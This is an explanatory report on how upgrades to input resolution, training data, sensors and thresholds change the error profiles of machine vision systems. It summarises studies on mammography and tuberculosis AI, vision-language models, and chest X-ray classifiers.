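# How the reliability of machine vision changes when resolution or training data is extended

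## What is being extended, and what counts as reliability?

Machine vision is the use of computers to draw conclusions from images, such as whether a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) shows a suspicious mass or whether a pedestrian is standing in front of a car. Most machine vision systems now learn their task from examples instead of following rules written by developers. Developers collect a large set of images together with the correct answers, called the training data, and adjust the parameters of a neural network until its outputs match those answers. The result is a learned perception system. It rarely stays the same for long, because hospitals replace scanners, carmakers fit sharper cameras, and software companies retrain their models on more images. Any change of sensor, input resolution, training data or model is an upgrade, and it produces a new version of the system.

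Upgrading a machine vision system usually raises its average accuracy, but reliability also includes which cases the system gets wrong and whether its outputs still mean what users think they mean. In *Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products when reading chest X-rays*, Qin, Barrett and colleagues (2022) tested old and new versions of two commercial tuberculosis detection products on 12,890 X-rays from Dhaka. Both new versions were better than the old ones at distinguishing people with tuberculosis from those without it. Yet a clinic that moved from version 6 to version 7 of one product, CAD4TB, and kept its cut-off score at 60 would have caught 88% of tuberculosis cases, down from 92%.

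### From sensor to decision

A sensor first turns light or X-rays into an array of pixel values, and software inside the device then sharpens the picture, suppresses noise and adjusts the contrast. In mammography, this processing is meant for human viewers, but AI products also use its output, largely because hospitals rarely store the unprocessed data for long (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, 2026). The audit covered 498 machines in the United Kingdom over about a year. It found seven models, each running between two and seven versions of the workstation software. Processing settings also varied, and five screening units with Fujifilm equipment had five different settings. Two clinics with the same make of scanner can therefore supply the same AI with noticeably different pictures.

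Software then shrinks most large images before the model receives them, because more pixels require more computation. The number of pixels left is the input resolution, which can be much lower than the resolution the sensor recorded. Anthropic's *Vision*, the documentation for image input to its Claude models, gives exact limits. Claude is a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. It processes an image in patches of 28 × 28 pixels, each of which is one visual token. Models before Claude 4.7 accept at most 1,568 pixels on the long edge and 1,568 visual tokens, while later models accept up to 2,576 pixels and 4,784 tokens. A 4K photograph of 3840 × 2160 pixels shrinks to 1456 × 819 for the older models and to 2576 × 1449 for the newer ones.

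An object's apparent size is its size in pixels when the image reaches the model. *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues, 2019) gives this as *r* × *s* for an object *r* pixels across in an image resized by a factor *s*. A road sign 60 pixels wide in the 4K photograph has an apparent width of about 23 pixels in the older Claude models and about 40 in the newer ones. Cropping also changes apparent size, which doubles if software cuts out a region half as wide as the image and scales it to the usual output size. Touvron and colleagues point out that a convolutional network (a long-established type of image network) has no built-in ability to recognise an object regardless of scale and has to learn it from examples.

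The model then converts the pixels into a score, the number it gives for a finding. This can take several steps, as it does in *Transpara*, a commercial mammogram reader. According to *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, a Swedish study that used version 1.5.0, the software first evens out differences in intensity between manufacturers. One set of networks detects calcifications and another detects soft-tissue lesions. The system combines their findings into suspicious regions, each scored from 1 to 100. It also gives the whole examination a score from 1 to 10 that reflects the most suspicious finding.

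The last step in the chain is the decision threshold, the score above which the system reports a finding. In that version of Transpara, the default threshold for marking regions was 60, and the user could change it. People choose the threshold, and much of what is attributed to an AI product depends on that choice. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of work from 2015 to 2025, found that the number of women recalled for further tests fell in some AI-assisted programmes and rose slightly in another. The review attributed this difference to where a programme sets its threshold and how it settles disagreements between readers. It also treated the saving in reading time as dependent on configuration.

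### What "higher resolution" and "more data" can mean

A higher-resolution sensor captures more pixels, but the model may not receive them. For the older Claude models, photographs of 1920 × 1080 and 3840 × 2160 pixels are both reduced to 1456 × 819, even though the second has four times as many pixels. The resized images may still differ in noise or sharpness, so changing the camera is not necessarily harmless, but most of the extra detail is lost.

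A different upgrade is to downscale images less before they reach the model, so that the software passes on more pixels from the same sensor. This can happen unintentionally. Anthropic applies the higher limits automatically from Claude 4.7 on, so a customer who switches to a newer model also changes the input resolution for large images. Google's *Media resolution*, the corresponding documentation for the Gemini models, describes a setting that users can adjust for each image, from low to ultra-high. Two users of the same Gemini version may therefore be running it at different input resolutions.

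A developer can also train the model at a higher resolution, so that its parameters adapt to objects that appear larger. In *Impact of Input Resolution on Mammographic Mass Detection*, Buyukdemirci and Saritas (2026) shrank mammograms of up to 3580 × 2812 pixels to six sizes between 512 × 416 and 1600 × 1280. They trained 18 detectors at each size, with the same preprocessing, starting weights and evaluation procedure throughout. These controls make it possible to attribute a difference to resolution, which is seldom possible with commercial upgrades because they tend to bundle several changes.

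Training data can also be extended in several ways. Developers may add more images from the hospitals, devices or roads that supplied the existing ones, but those sources can be very unevenly represented. In the collection of some 40,000 mammography studies described in *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare*, 71.3% came from Hologic machines and 7.3% from GE machines, and a single software configuration of one Hologic model accounted for 45.8%. Another 10,000 studies in the same proportions would include only about 730 from GE. Adding new sources, such as other scanners, countries or weather conditions, widens the range of images. Adding new labels or classes changes what the system learns to do, as when a developer corrects old annotations or splits "pedestrian" into pedestrians and people on scooters.

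Outsiders often cannot tell which of these took place. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares versions 1.7 and 2.1 of Transpara on 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations. According to the manufacturer, the newer version used training data from more equipment vendors and breast centres, but also a different architecture and a new way of sampling the data. The comparison measures the release as a whole, so it cannot isolate the effect of the added data.

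### Counting errors

Most of this report uses three measures of reliability. Accuracy is the share of cases that the system gets right. Sensitivity is the share of positive cases (those that contain what the system is meant to detect) that it reports. Specificity is the share of negative cases in which it reports nothing.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 images, of which 100 show a pedestrian. Version A of a detector misses 20 of the pedestrians and raises 30 false alarms. Version B misses 40 and raises 10.

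| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians missed, of 100 | 20 | 40 |
| False alarms, of 900 | 30 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 60% |
| Specificity | 96.7% | 98.9% |

Versions A and B each make 50 errors, so their accuracy is the same, but B misses twice as many pedestrians. They differ in their error profiles, meaning which kinds of errors each makes, how often, and on which inputs. Accuracy also depends on how common pedestrians are. If only 10 of the 1,000 images showed one and both versions kept their sensitivity and specificity, A would make 35 errors and B only 15. B would then be more accurate (98.5% against 96.5%) while still missing twice as many pedestrians. The totals also don't show which pedestrians each version misses. B may miss some that A detected, even if B is better overall, and each such case is called a negative flip.

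B is not necessarily the worse model. Raising a threshold produces fewer false alarms and more misses, so A and B could even be the same model at two thresholds. To compare models without choosing a threshold, researchers commonly use the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold. The AUC equals the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, so it is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing.

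The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, not their values, so it can rise even as an existing cut-off stops working. This happened with the tuberculosis reader CAD4TB. From version 6 to version 7, its AUC rose from 0.823 to 0.903, while the median score for people without tuberculosis fell from 53.0 to 9.6 and the 10th percentile for people with tuberculosis fell from 61 to 49.8. A cut-off of 60 had been just low enough to catch nine in ten patients with version 6, but it was too high for version 7. Qin and colleagues found that with the cut-off lowered to 50, version 7 reached 90% sensitivity with a specificity of 72.8%, compared with 61.4% for version 6 at the same sensitivity.

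Calibration, a separate property, is the agreement between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated detector gives 80% confidence to each of a hundred findings, about eighty of them are correct. Scores on other scales need not correspond to probabilities in this way. In the Norwegian data, 5.5% of the examinations that Transpara 2.1 gave its top score of 10 had a screen-detected cancer. The system ranks examinations well, with an AUC of 0.976 for such cancers, but a score of 10 does not mean that cancer is nearly certain.

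All these figures can differ between slices, which are defined parts of the test data such as night scenes or patients over 60. In the Dhaka study, every release did worse on people who had previously had tuberculosis, with AUCs between 0.706 and 0.841, compared with 0.846 to 0.918 for new cases. A single overall figure can miss such differences. *Effect of Input Resolution on Retinal Vessel Segmentation Performance* (2026) reports on a network that traces blood vessels in photographs of the retina. On three of its five datasets, training on smaller images lowered sensitivity to thin vessels by up to 15.8 percentage points. The Dice score, a standard measure of overlap between the traced and the true vessels, did not capture this drop.

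Measured reliability also depends on which cases count as positives. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested a Google mammogram reader on 115,973 women. Its sensitivity was 0.541 when the positives included cancers found up to 39 months after the screen, and 0.913 when they included only cancers found by the original screening.

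### The four conditions of a performance claim

A performance claim is a statement that a given version reaches a given level of performance on a given task, population and setting. "90% sensitivity" is an incomplete description of a product because, even with the task and the answer key fixed, the figure holds only for one version, one input pipeline (everything that happens to the image before it reaches the model), one threshold and one population. Medical reporting standards already reflect this. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a minimum list of what such studies should report, drawn up after consulting more than 240 people. *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* has separate items for the capture devices and software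 version, image acquisition and preprocessing, the choice of cut-offs, and how well the data represent the intended population.

An upgrade can invalidate a claim at any of the four. A new version is the obvious case, and Qin and colleagues recommend evaluating each release as if it were a new product. A change to the input pipeline is easier to overlook, because the AI itself may not have changed. Mackenzie and colleagues cite a study in which an AI began to recall about four times as many women after an upgrade to the image-processing software that barely changed how the images looked. Recalls returned to normal after the threshold was readjusted. Newer imaging software can also improve performance. In *The impact of updated imaging software*, three models judged breast lesions from ultrasound measurements of tissue stiffness. With the updated software, the AUC rose from 0.902 to 0.941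 for one model and from 0.872 to 0.934 for another, but fell from 0.894 to 0.847 for the third. The evidence for the fall is the weakest of the three (*p* = 0.045), but the results give little support to the idea that better images help every model.

A threshold that suits one device may fail on another. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran one commercial AI on images from three scanner models in a Swiss screening programme. The best thresholds were 37 for the Siemens model, 30 for the GE and 16 for the Philips. With a common threshold of 23, the AI failed to flag 12 of the 33 screen-detected cancers on the Philips scanner, and 2 on each of the others. The numbers are small and different women attended the different sites, but Philips scores were still roughly ten points lower on average after adjusting for age, breast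 density and similar factors. Resetting the threshold only partly helped, raising sensitivity on the Philips images from 65.7% to 77.1%.

The population can change because people put an upgraded system to new uses, as when a carmaker extends a detector with a better camera to night driving. It can also drift unnoticed. Kelly and colleagues installed the Google system at 12 London screening sites in 2023, with thresholds set on data from 2016, and ran it without letting it influence care. In the first weeks it would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. The AUC was 0.98, the same as in the older data. It is hard to say how much of the high recall rate came from the women screened and how much from the equipment. Human readers' results had also shifted, which suggests a change in the cases, but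 in the older data the AI had already recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer Hologic machine, against 6.3% on its predecessor.

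## What happens when an unchanged model receives higher-resolution images?

The simplest upgrade is to give the model higher-resolution images without retraining it. Its weights (the parameters set during training) stay fixed, so any change in its answers comes from the input. As resolution increases, accuracy usually rises at first and then levels off or falls. Even when average accuracy barely changes, some right answers become wrong and vice versa.

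### The mismatch between training and use

Touvron and colleagues traced much of this behaviour in image classifiers to the apparent size of objects. In their derivation, an object *R* metres wide at a distance of *Z* metres covers *r* = *fR*/*Z* pixels, where *f* is the focal length in pixels. For an image of *H* × *W* pixels, *f* = *k*√(*HW*), where *k* depends only on the camera's field of view. Most cameras have a field of view between 40° and 60°, which puts *k* close to 1. Doubling the number of sensor pixels in each direction therefore doubles the width of every object in pixels.

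Software then resizes the image, and it usually does so differently in training and in use. During training, developers commonly cut a random region out of each photograph and scale it to a fixed square, so that the network sees objects at many sizes. Take a square photograph with sides of √(*HW*) pixels and a square region that covers a share *σ*² of its area. The region has sides of *σ*√(*HW*) pixels, so scaling it to *K* pixels multiplies every length by *K*/(*σ*√(*HW*)). The apparent size of the object in training is then

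*r*(training) = (*kK*/*σ*) × (*R*/*Z*).

In use, the software scales the whole photograph to a side of *L* pixels and keeps the centre, which gives

*r*(use) = *kL* × (*R*/*Z*).

The term *HW* no longer appears in either formula, so a higher-resolution camera with the same field of view does not change apparent size if the software still resizes images to the same *K* and *L*. Apparent size changes when the software passes more pixels to the model, or when a new lens changes the field of view and therefore *k*.

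Dividing the second formula by the first gives *σL*/*K*, the ratio of an object's apparent size in use to its apparent size in training. In standard setups *L*/*K* is about 1.15 and *σ* ranges from 0.28 to 1, so the ratio can be as low as a third. On average it is about 0.80, and enlarging the images in use by a factor of 1/0.80, or 1.25, should correct the mismatch. For a network trained on 224-pixel squares, that means using squares of about 280 pixels.

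Touvron and colleagues tested this on ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, using ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The middle column of the table gives the accuracy of a network trained at 224 pixels, with its weights unchanged. The right-hand column gives its accuracy after a correction explained below.

| Image size in use (pixels) | Accuracy, weights unchanged | Accuracy after correction |
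|---|---|---|
| 64 | 29.4% | 41.7% |
| 128 | 65.4% | 67.7% |
| 224 | 77.0% | 77.1% |
| 288 | 78.4% | 78.6% |
| 384 | 77.7% | 79.0% |
| 448 | 76.6% | 78.4% |

The unchanged network does best at 288 pixels, close to the predicted 280. At 448 pixels it does slightly worse than at its training size of 224, although it receives four times as many pixels. Typical ImageNet photographs are only about 500 pixels wide, so the largest sizes add little real detail. Distance from the training size also matters, since a network trained at 64 pixels reached 68.2% accuracy on 128-pixel images but only 13.0% at 448.

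A control experiment supports the explanation. A network trained on crops of a fixed size, without the random rescaling that makes objects look bigger, lost most of the benefit. Its accuracy rose only from 74.6% at 224 pixels to 75.2% at 256, then fell to 71.7% at 384.

The decline at large sizes has a second cause inside the network. The last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 produces a grid of activations (intermediate values), and a pooling layer averages them over the grid before the final layer picks a category. The grid has 7 × 7 positions for a 224-pixel image, 2 × 2 for a 64-pixel image and 14 × 14 for a 448-pixel image. Averages over fewer positions vary more. At 64 pixels, 29.8% of the averages were zero, compared with 0.5% at 224, and 11.9% exceeded 2, compared with 1.2%. At 448 pixels, there were fewer zeros and less spread than at 224. In both cases, the final layer receives values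 distributed differently from those it was trained on.

The correction is to retrain the model briefly at the new size, adjusting only the final layer and the normalisation step just before pooling. This raised the best accuracy to 79.0% and moved the peak from 288 to 384 pixels. The result is technically a new model, although most of the weights stay the same. The team also tried correcting the statistics without retraining, using a formula that maps the new distribution of averages back to the old one. Accuracy was then 78.4% at 288 pixels and 76.5% at 448, no better than the unchanged model. The shift in the overall distribution therefore doesn't fully explain what goes wrong, perhaps because individual activations shift in different ways.

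### How vision-language models take in larger images

Vision-language models add further steps between the image and the answer. A vision encoder turns image patches, often 14 or 16 pixels wide, into visual tokens. A connecting layer converts these tokens into a form that a language model can process, and the language model writes the answer. Doubling an image's width and height quadruples the number of patches, so every developer needs some way to limit the computation.

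*Can't Find Waldo* (Schild and de Melo, 2026) describes the main ways models handle large images. Early models such as LLaVA-1.5 resize every image to one fixed resolution, which discards the extra pixels of a large photograph before processing. Tiling models cut a large image into several crops and add a small thumbnail of the whole. Native-resolution models, such as Alibaba's Qwen-VL series and Mistral's Pixtral, accept images at their original size and produce more tokens for larger ones.

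Even models that accept images at native resolution limit the number of visual tokens per image, and software shrinks any image that exceeds the limit. Anthropic sets such limits for the Claude models.

### When the extra pixels carry real detail

The most direct way to test the effect of real detail is to remove some of it from sharp images. For *Res-Bench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) shrank images more than 1,344 pixels wide and high to 12 sizes each, from 112 to 1,344 pixels on the longer side. After discarding questions that two strong models could both answer without the image, they asked eight models the same 1,200 questions at every size. The eight models date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are an outdated measure of what the best systems can do.

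Accuracy rose steeply with resolution and then levelled off. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 42.0% at 112 pixels, 58.4% at 560 and 59.5% at 1,344. Across the eight models, going from 560 to 1,344 pixels, which increases the total pixel count nearly sixfold, added between 0.9 and 5.1 percentage points. The benefit depended heavily on the task. Straight lines fitted to the results imply a gain of about 46 points across the whole range for reading text, but only about 2 points for questions about the scene as a whole. Reading improved mostly after the letters reached a minimum clarity, and then levelled off.

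Li and colleagues conclude that these models lack resolution robustness, meaning stable performance across image sizes. They measure this with the absolute continuous error (ACE), which adds up the changes in accuracy from each size to the next, and the relative continuous error (RCE), which divides ACE by average accuracy. Both measures count improvements as instability. The accuracy of MiniCPM-o 2.6 never fell from one size to the next, yet its ACE of 0.222 is worse than Gemini's 0.201. Qwen2.5-VL had the worst ACE, 0.299, but declines account for only 0.031 of it. On this evidence, overall accuracy seldom falls much when an image gains real detail.

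The effect of a harsher reduction also depends on the task. In *VisualDeltas*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL on images at full size and with each side cut to a tenth, which leaves 1% of the pixels. Without any retraining, the model's accuracy fell from 67.9% at full size to 33.5% at the reduced size on HiTab, a set of questions about complex tables. It fell from 60.0% to 50.6% on VQA v2, which asks about everyday photographs, and from 24.9% to 24.0% on MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams. Huang and colleagues attribute the small difference in mathematics to clean, simple diagrams that remain readable when shrunk. The model also failed about three quarters of these problems at full size, which left less room for its accuracy to fall.

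On the table questions, the model's responses tended to be longer and less accurate when the images were shrunk. Poor images did not make its answers more cautious, so a user who took a detailed explanation as a sign that the model could see the table clearly would be misled.

Reading does not always improve with resolution, however. In *ReadBench*, Clavié and Brand (2025) turned text into images of A4 pages and varied the resolution from 72 to 300 pixels per inch. The scores of Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly changed. This is compatible with the steep gains that Li and colleagues found, because the text may already have been clear enough to read at the lowest resolution. The pages used 12-point type, which is 12 pixels high at 72 pixels per inch, since a point is 1/72 of an inch. Clavié and Brand tested only one model, on clean printed text, so the result is not evidence about handwriting or photographed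 documents.

Some errors depend little on resolution. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked models to follow a spiral line and list the eight coloured dots along it in order. As the turns of the spiral moved closer together, the share of sequences that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got right fell from 94.7% to 20.3%, while people stayed near 99%. In most models, a growing share of the failures came from jumping to a dot on the neighbouring turn. Doubling the input resolution did not substantially restore accuracy, and even at the original resolution no patch contained more than one dot.

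A related experiment by Hong and colleagues on a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, suggests why. The team trained simple classifiers on the activations of its vision encoder. The classifiers could always recover the colour of the current dot. They could recover the colour of the next dot along the line in 57.0% of cases when the line was alone, and in 36.6% when two other lines ran nearby. The activations encoded the dots more reliably than the connections between them, a problem that a sharper image does not address.

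### When the extra pixels carry no detail

Enlarging a small image adds pixels but no new information about the scene. The software computes the new pixels from neighbouring ones, which is called interpolation. A hospital might enlarge its archived images, for instance, to match those from a new scanner. An ideal model would give the same answers for the enlarged images as for the originals.

Li and colleagues used Qwen2.5-VL to separate the effect of detail from the effect of image size. The model scored 53.2% on 448-pixel images. Padding them to 896 pixels with a blank border, which added no detail, raised the score to 55.3%. Super-resolution to the same size, in which another model fills in plausible detail, raised it only slightly more, to 55.8%. Genuine 896-pixel images gave 59.8%, so super-resolution recovered less than half of the benefit of real detail. With 224-pixel originals, super-resolution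 had a clearer advantage over the border, at 47.8% against 43.8%, but still scored far below the genuine images.

The border results suggest that the number of tokens by itself affects answers. Too many blank tokens can also lower the score, which fell to 52.5% with a border up to 1,344 pixels. These differences are small, however, and come from a single model.

Schild and de Melo tested the effect more broadly, with ten models from five families. They took 1,000 image-question pairs, 200 from each of five benchmarks, and made several versions of each image without changing its content. They enlarged some versions 1.5 to 6 times by interpolation, and made others by placing the original at the centre or top-left corner of a white canvas that was larger in one or both directions. They did not use super-resolution because it produced invented textures and other artefacts in early trials.

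They propose three ways in which such changes can cause errors:

- Information loss: an image that exceeds the token budget has to shrink. If the image includes a wide border, the picture inside it shrinks too and loses real detail.
- Tokenization artefacts: after a shift or a change of scale, the boundaries between patches cut through different parts of an object, and each token covers more or less of it.
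- Attention dilution: a language model that receives thousands of extra tokens may give less weight to the few that matter for the question.

Two metrics measure the effects, one for questions the model answered correctly on the original image and one for those it got wrong. The area under the scaling curve (AUSC) is the share of initially correct answers that stay correct, averaged over the different scales, so a value of 1 means that the model lost none of them. The prediction variance score (PVS) is the share of initially wrong answers that become correct after a transformation. In this report's terms, a low AUSC means many negative flips and a high PVS means many positive flips, although both kinds of flip occur within one model.

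The table gives results for six of the ten models, with the picture at the centre of the canvas wherever there is a border.

| Model | Accuracy on originals | AUSC, enlarged | AUSC, border in both directions | AUSC, border in one direction | PVS, enlarged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 56.2% | 0.851 | 0.850 | 0.786 | 0.334 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 60.4% | 0.871 | 0.870 | 0.858 | 0.349 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.7% | 0.683 | 0.866 | 0.842 | 0.398 |
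| Llama-3.2-11B | 49.9% | 0.777 | 0.719 | 0.569 | 0.475 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 35.2% | 0.751 | 0.673 | 0.723 | 0.306 |
| Pixtral-12B | 49.9% | 0.890 | 0.707 | 0.521 | 0.349 |

Qwen3-VL-8B, the most accurate model on the original images, was the least stable when the images grew. It lost almost a third of its right answers on average, while Pixtral lost 11%. But Pixtral lost nearly half when the canvas grew in one direction. A model that is stable under one kind of change can therefore be fragile under another, and its accuracy on the original images does not predict its stability under either.

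The shape of the image mattered more than attention dilution. Extending the canvas in one direction produces fewer tokens than extending it in both, yet it harmed the performance of most models more. LLaVA-1.5 was an exception when the picture was at the centre. Schild and de Melo conclude that unusual proportions disrupt how a model encodes each patch's position. White space alone does not seem to be the problem, because in a separate test all models did better when white replaced the irrelevant parts of high-resolution images. However, that test also removed distracting content, so it does not fully isolate the effect of white space.

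Schild and de Melo also argue that only a small fraction of wrong answers reflect real limits in reasoning. For Llama-3.2, 11.4% of all questions stayed wrong under every condition, and another 38.7% were wrong on the original image but right under at least one alternative. This is weak evidence, because a model that guesses will eventually guess right if it has enough attempts. MME, one of the five benchmarks, consists of yes-or-no questions, so changing a wrong answer always makes it right. The reported PVS values are also difficult to interpret. If they were simple averages over the scales, Pixtral's accuracy on enlarged images would be about 62%, far above the 49.9% it reached on the originals. They may instead count a question as corrected if the model answers it correctly at any scale.

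Guessing also lowers AUSC, since a model will lose some of the answers it got right by luck. Neither score measures how many answers a trivial change to the image would have altered.

### When a single pixel changes the answer

*Reading Right, Answering Wrong* (Lin, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compares an unchanged model's performance at different image resolutions. It focuses on the visual configuration, meaning the internal image dimensions, the division into tiles and the grid of tokens that a model uses for an image of a given size. The configuration changes in jumps. For example, if a model rounds the width of an image down to a multiple of 28 pixels, an image 1,007 pixels wide produces 35 columns of tokens and one 1,008 pixels wide produces 36. The sizes at which the configuration changes are called configuration boundaries.

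In one example, a difference of one pixel in height made the model MiniCPM-V 4.5 divide an image into two tiles instead of four. Its answer to a question about the number below the name "LOPEZ" changed from the correct 24 to 1.

To find out how common this is, Lin and colleagues made two pairs of images from each source image, with the images in each pair differing by one pixel in height or width. That pixel switched the configuration in the crossing pair but not in the control pair. The correctness-flip rate is the share of pairs in which the model answers correctly for only one of the two images. The excess associated with the boundary is the rate for crossing pairs minus the rate for control pairs. The models always output their most likely next word, so random variation in the wording cannot explain the flips.

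Across seven models and four benchmarks, the crossing pairs had on average 5.59 percentage points more flips. The excess was largest for questions about documents, at 7.32 points, and smallest for everyday photographs, at 3.84. It was above zero in 27 of the 28 combinations of model and benchmark, and the 95% confidence interval excluded zero in 19 of them. The highest figures came from InternVL3-8B, for which some benchmarks supplied only a few dozen images, but the average would still be about 4.8 points without that model.

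In a crossing pair, both the pixels and the configuration change. Lin and colleagues separated the two effects by processing each image under both configurations, so that they could change either the image or the configuration while keeping the other fixed. In all four model families they examined this way, changing the configuration caused more flips than changing the image did, by 3.56 to 7.93 points. How a model divides an image therefore affects its answers even when the pixels stay the same.

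Convolutional networks showed a simpler form of this sensitivity years earlier. When Touvron and colleagues increased ResNet-50's image size one pixel at a time, accuracy rose overall but dropped at multiples of 32, where the size of the network's internal grid changes.

Using the same configuration for both images in a pair reduced disagreement in every model family, by between 3.3 and 9.0 points. It did not always improve accuracy, because a model can give the same wrong answer to both images. For MiniCPM, the configuration with more tiles raised accuracy by 3.03 points but used 37.6% more tokens, and the one with fewer tiles lowered accuracy by 2.66 points. For Qwen3-VL, both configurations were slightly less accurate than the default.

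A bad configuration can lead to a wrong answer even when the relevant detail is still legible to the model. Lin and colleagues examined 300 errors that disappeared when they changed only the configuration. They kept the visual tokens that had led to the wrong answer and told the model which part of the image to read, without giving it the correct value. The model transcribed the complete target in 178 cases (59.3%). In these cases, the information had reached the language model, but the original question had not led the model to use it.

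An experiment on LLaVA-NeXT, a tiling model, gives similar evidence. Researchers blocked the language model's access to the tokens from the relevant region and measured how many answers changed. After subtracting the effect of blocking equally many tokens elsewhere, the share was 82.1% under the configuration that had produced right answers but only 38.5% under the one that had produced errors, which suggests that the model had relied less on the region when it erred. When the model was explicitly told to read the region, blocking had a similar effect under both configurations, at 71.8% and 74.4%. The experiment tested only this model, so the mechanism may differ in others.

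Guidance can often restore the original answer. Asking the models to check their answers corrected 18.5% of the 178 errors with a readable target. Also pointing them to the target and having them transcribe the content before answering raised the total to 82.6%. Using annotations and reference values to help select the right passages from the models' own transcriptions raised it to 97.2%. These figures count an error as corrected if any of the methods worked, and the strongest help requires someone who already knows where the answer is or what it says. An ordinary user knows neither, and would also need to know which answers had changed.

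## Which errors change when a model is trained at higher resolution?

Developers can avoid many of the problems that arise when a model's weights stay fixed by training or fine-tuning it at the new resolution. In medical images, this mostly improves results for small targets and fine edges, with little improvement for large structures. In factory inspection, some methods became worse at recognising faulty parts even as they became better at outlining the faults.

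### How the new resolution affects training

Most directly, higher resolution gives small targets more pixels. In the mammography experiment by Buyukdemirci and Saritas, the smallest third of masses each covered less than 0.28% of the image. A mass at that limit is about 24 pixels across in an image 512 pixels high, and about 75 pixels across in one 1,600 pixels high. The last internal grid in ResNet-50, for example, has one position every 32 pixels, so the mass spans less than one position at the lower resolution and more than two at the higher.

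The same change can make large targets harder to detect. An activation's receptive field is the region of the image that can influence it. Its width in pixels depends on the network's architecture, so it stays the same when the images grow. A receptive field 200 pixels wide spans 78% of the width of a 256-pixel image but only 39% of a 512-pixel one. A receptive field that once covered a whole dent and its surroundings may then cover only the dent's smooth interior, which can look normal.

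Larger images also take more memory. Developers may respond by processing fewer images at a time, cutting images into crops or using fewer training images, any of which can change the errors. Buyukdemirci and Saritas kept the effective batch size constant by adding up the gradients from several small batches before each parameter update. Without such a precaution, differences in errors between two resolutions may be partly due to differences in the training procedure.

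Higher resolution also reveals finer texture. Some of it is useful, such as the thin edge of a collapsed lung, but some is noise, compression patterns or small lettering added by a scanner. If most of the sick patients in the training data came from one scanner, the network may learn that scanner's texture instead of the disease. These misleading cues were in the original images until shrinking removed them, whereas others can enter with new data sources. The fourfold rise in mammography recalls after an image-processing upgrade shows how strongly a network can react to details that people overlook.

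It is unclear how often higher resolution makes this worse. Kulkarni (2025), in *Sharpness Matters*, found some evidence to the contrary using saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence a prediction. The maps matched the true regions more closely for models trained at higher resolution. Part of the improvement may be geometric, because many saliency methods use the network's internal grid, which becomes finer as the images grow.

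### Small masses in mammograms

Buyukdemirci and Saritas measured detection with mAP50, a score from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed masses and wrong marks. A mark counts as correct if its box and the true box overlap by at least half of the area they cover together. From the lowest to the highest resolution, the median score rose from 0.626 to 0.660, though not at every step. For the smallest third of masses, it rose by 0.074, from 0.367 to 0.441, compared with 0.007 for medium masses and 0.032 for large ones. Small masses were the hardest to detect at every resolution.

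In one mammogram with two small, adjacent masses, one of nine models found both at the lowest resolution, while seven did at the highest. Median processing time rose from 24 to 114 milliseconds per image, which is still short for a screening clinic.

The evidence is weaker than it would seem from the number of models, because each size group contained only about 80 masses and the paper gives no confidence intervals. The analysis also leaves out 51 of the 108 combinations of model and resolution because they scored below 0.60, so the medians at different resolutions are not always based on the same models.

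A more serious gap for a safety claim is that the test covered only the 219 images with a mass and did not count false alarms on the other 3,781 test images. If the higher-resolution version had marked a false mass in an additional 5% of those images, it would have produced about 190 more false alarms with the same score. The experiment therefore supports the claim that higher resolution helps to find small masses, but it does not show how many unnecessary follow-up tests would result.

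### Findings on chest X-rays

Digital chest X-rays typically measure about 2,000 × 2,500 pixels, but according to *Assessing the Impact of Image Resolution on Deep Learning*, most studies that outline structures in them shrink the images to 224 × 224, about 1% of the original pixels, because of hardware limits. In *The Effect of Image Resolution on Deep Learning in Radiography*, Sabottke and Spieler (2020) were among the first to test systematically how this shrinking affects performance. They trained convolutional networks on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, at sizes from 32 to 600 pixels, and obtained the best AUCs between 256 and 448 pixels.

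A much larger comparison, *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues, 2025), gives results by type of finding. The researchers used 816,183 X-rays from seven collections and fine-tuned two kinds of network, the convolutional ConvNeXt-B and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, which divides an image into patches. The table shows AUC on a scale from 0 to 100, with changes calculated from unrounded values.

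| Type of finding | AUC at 224 pixels | AUC at 512 pixels | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small focal lesions | 78.6 | 82.1 | +3.5 |
| Findings that depend on a visible boundary | 87.2 | 89.6 | +2.3 |
| Diffuse or textural findings | 81.7 | 82.6 | +0.9 |
| Large structures | 89.9 | 90.2 | +0.2 |

The AUC for pneumothorax, a boundary-dependent finding in which air collects between the lung and the chest wall, rose from 89.2 to 91.5 at the higher resolution. The AUC for an enlarged heart was 88.7 at both resolutions. This is the pattern to expect if the benefit comes from detail that shrinking the images had removed.

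These figures use the best network at each resolution for each dataset, so they do not show how any one network changes with resolution. For example, the score of one ViT pretrained on ImageNet fell from 88.3 to 86.4 on a Vietnamese dataset when its training resolution rose from 224 to 512 pixels.

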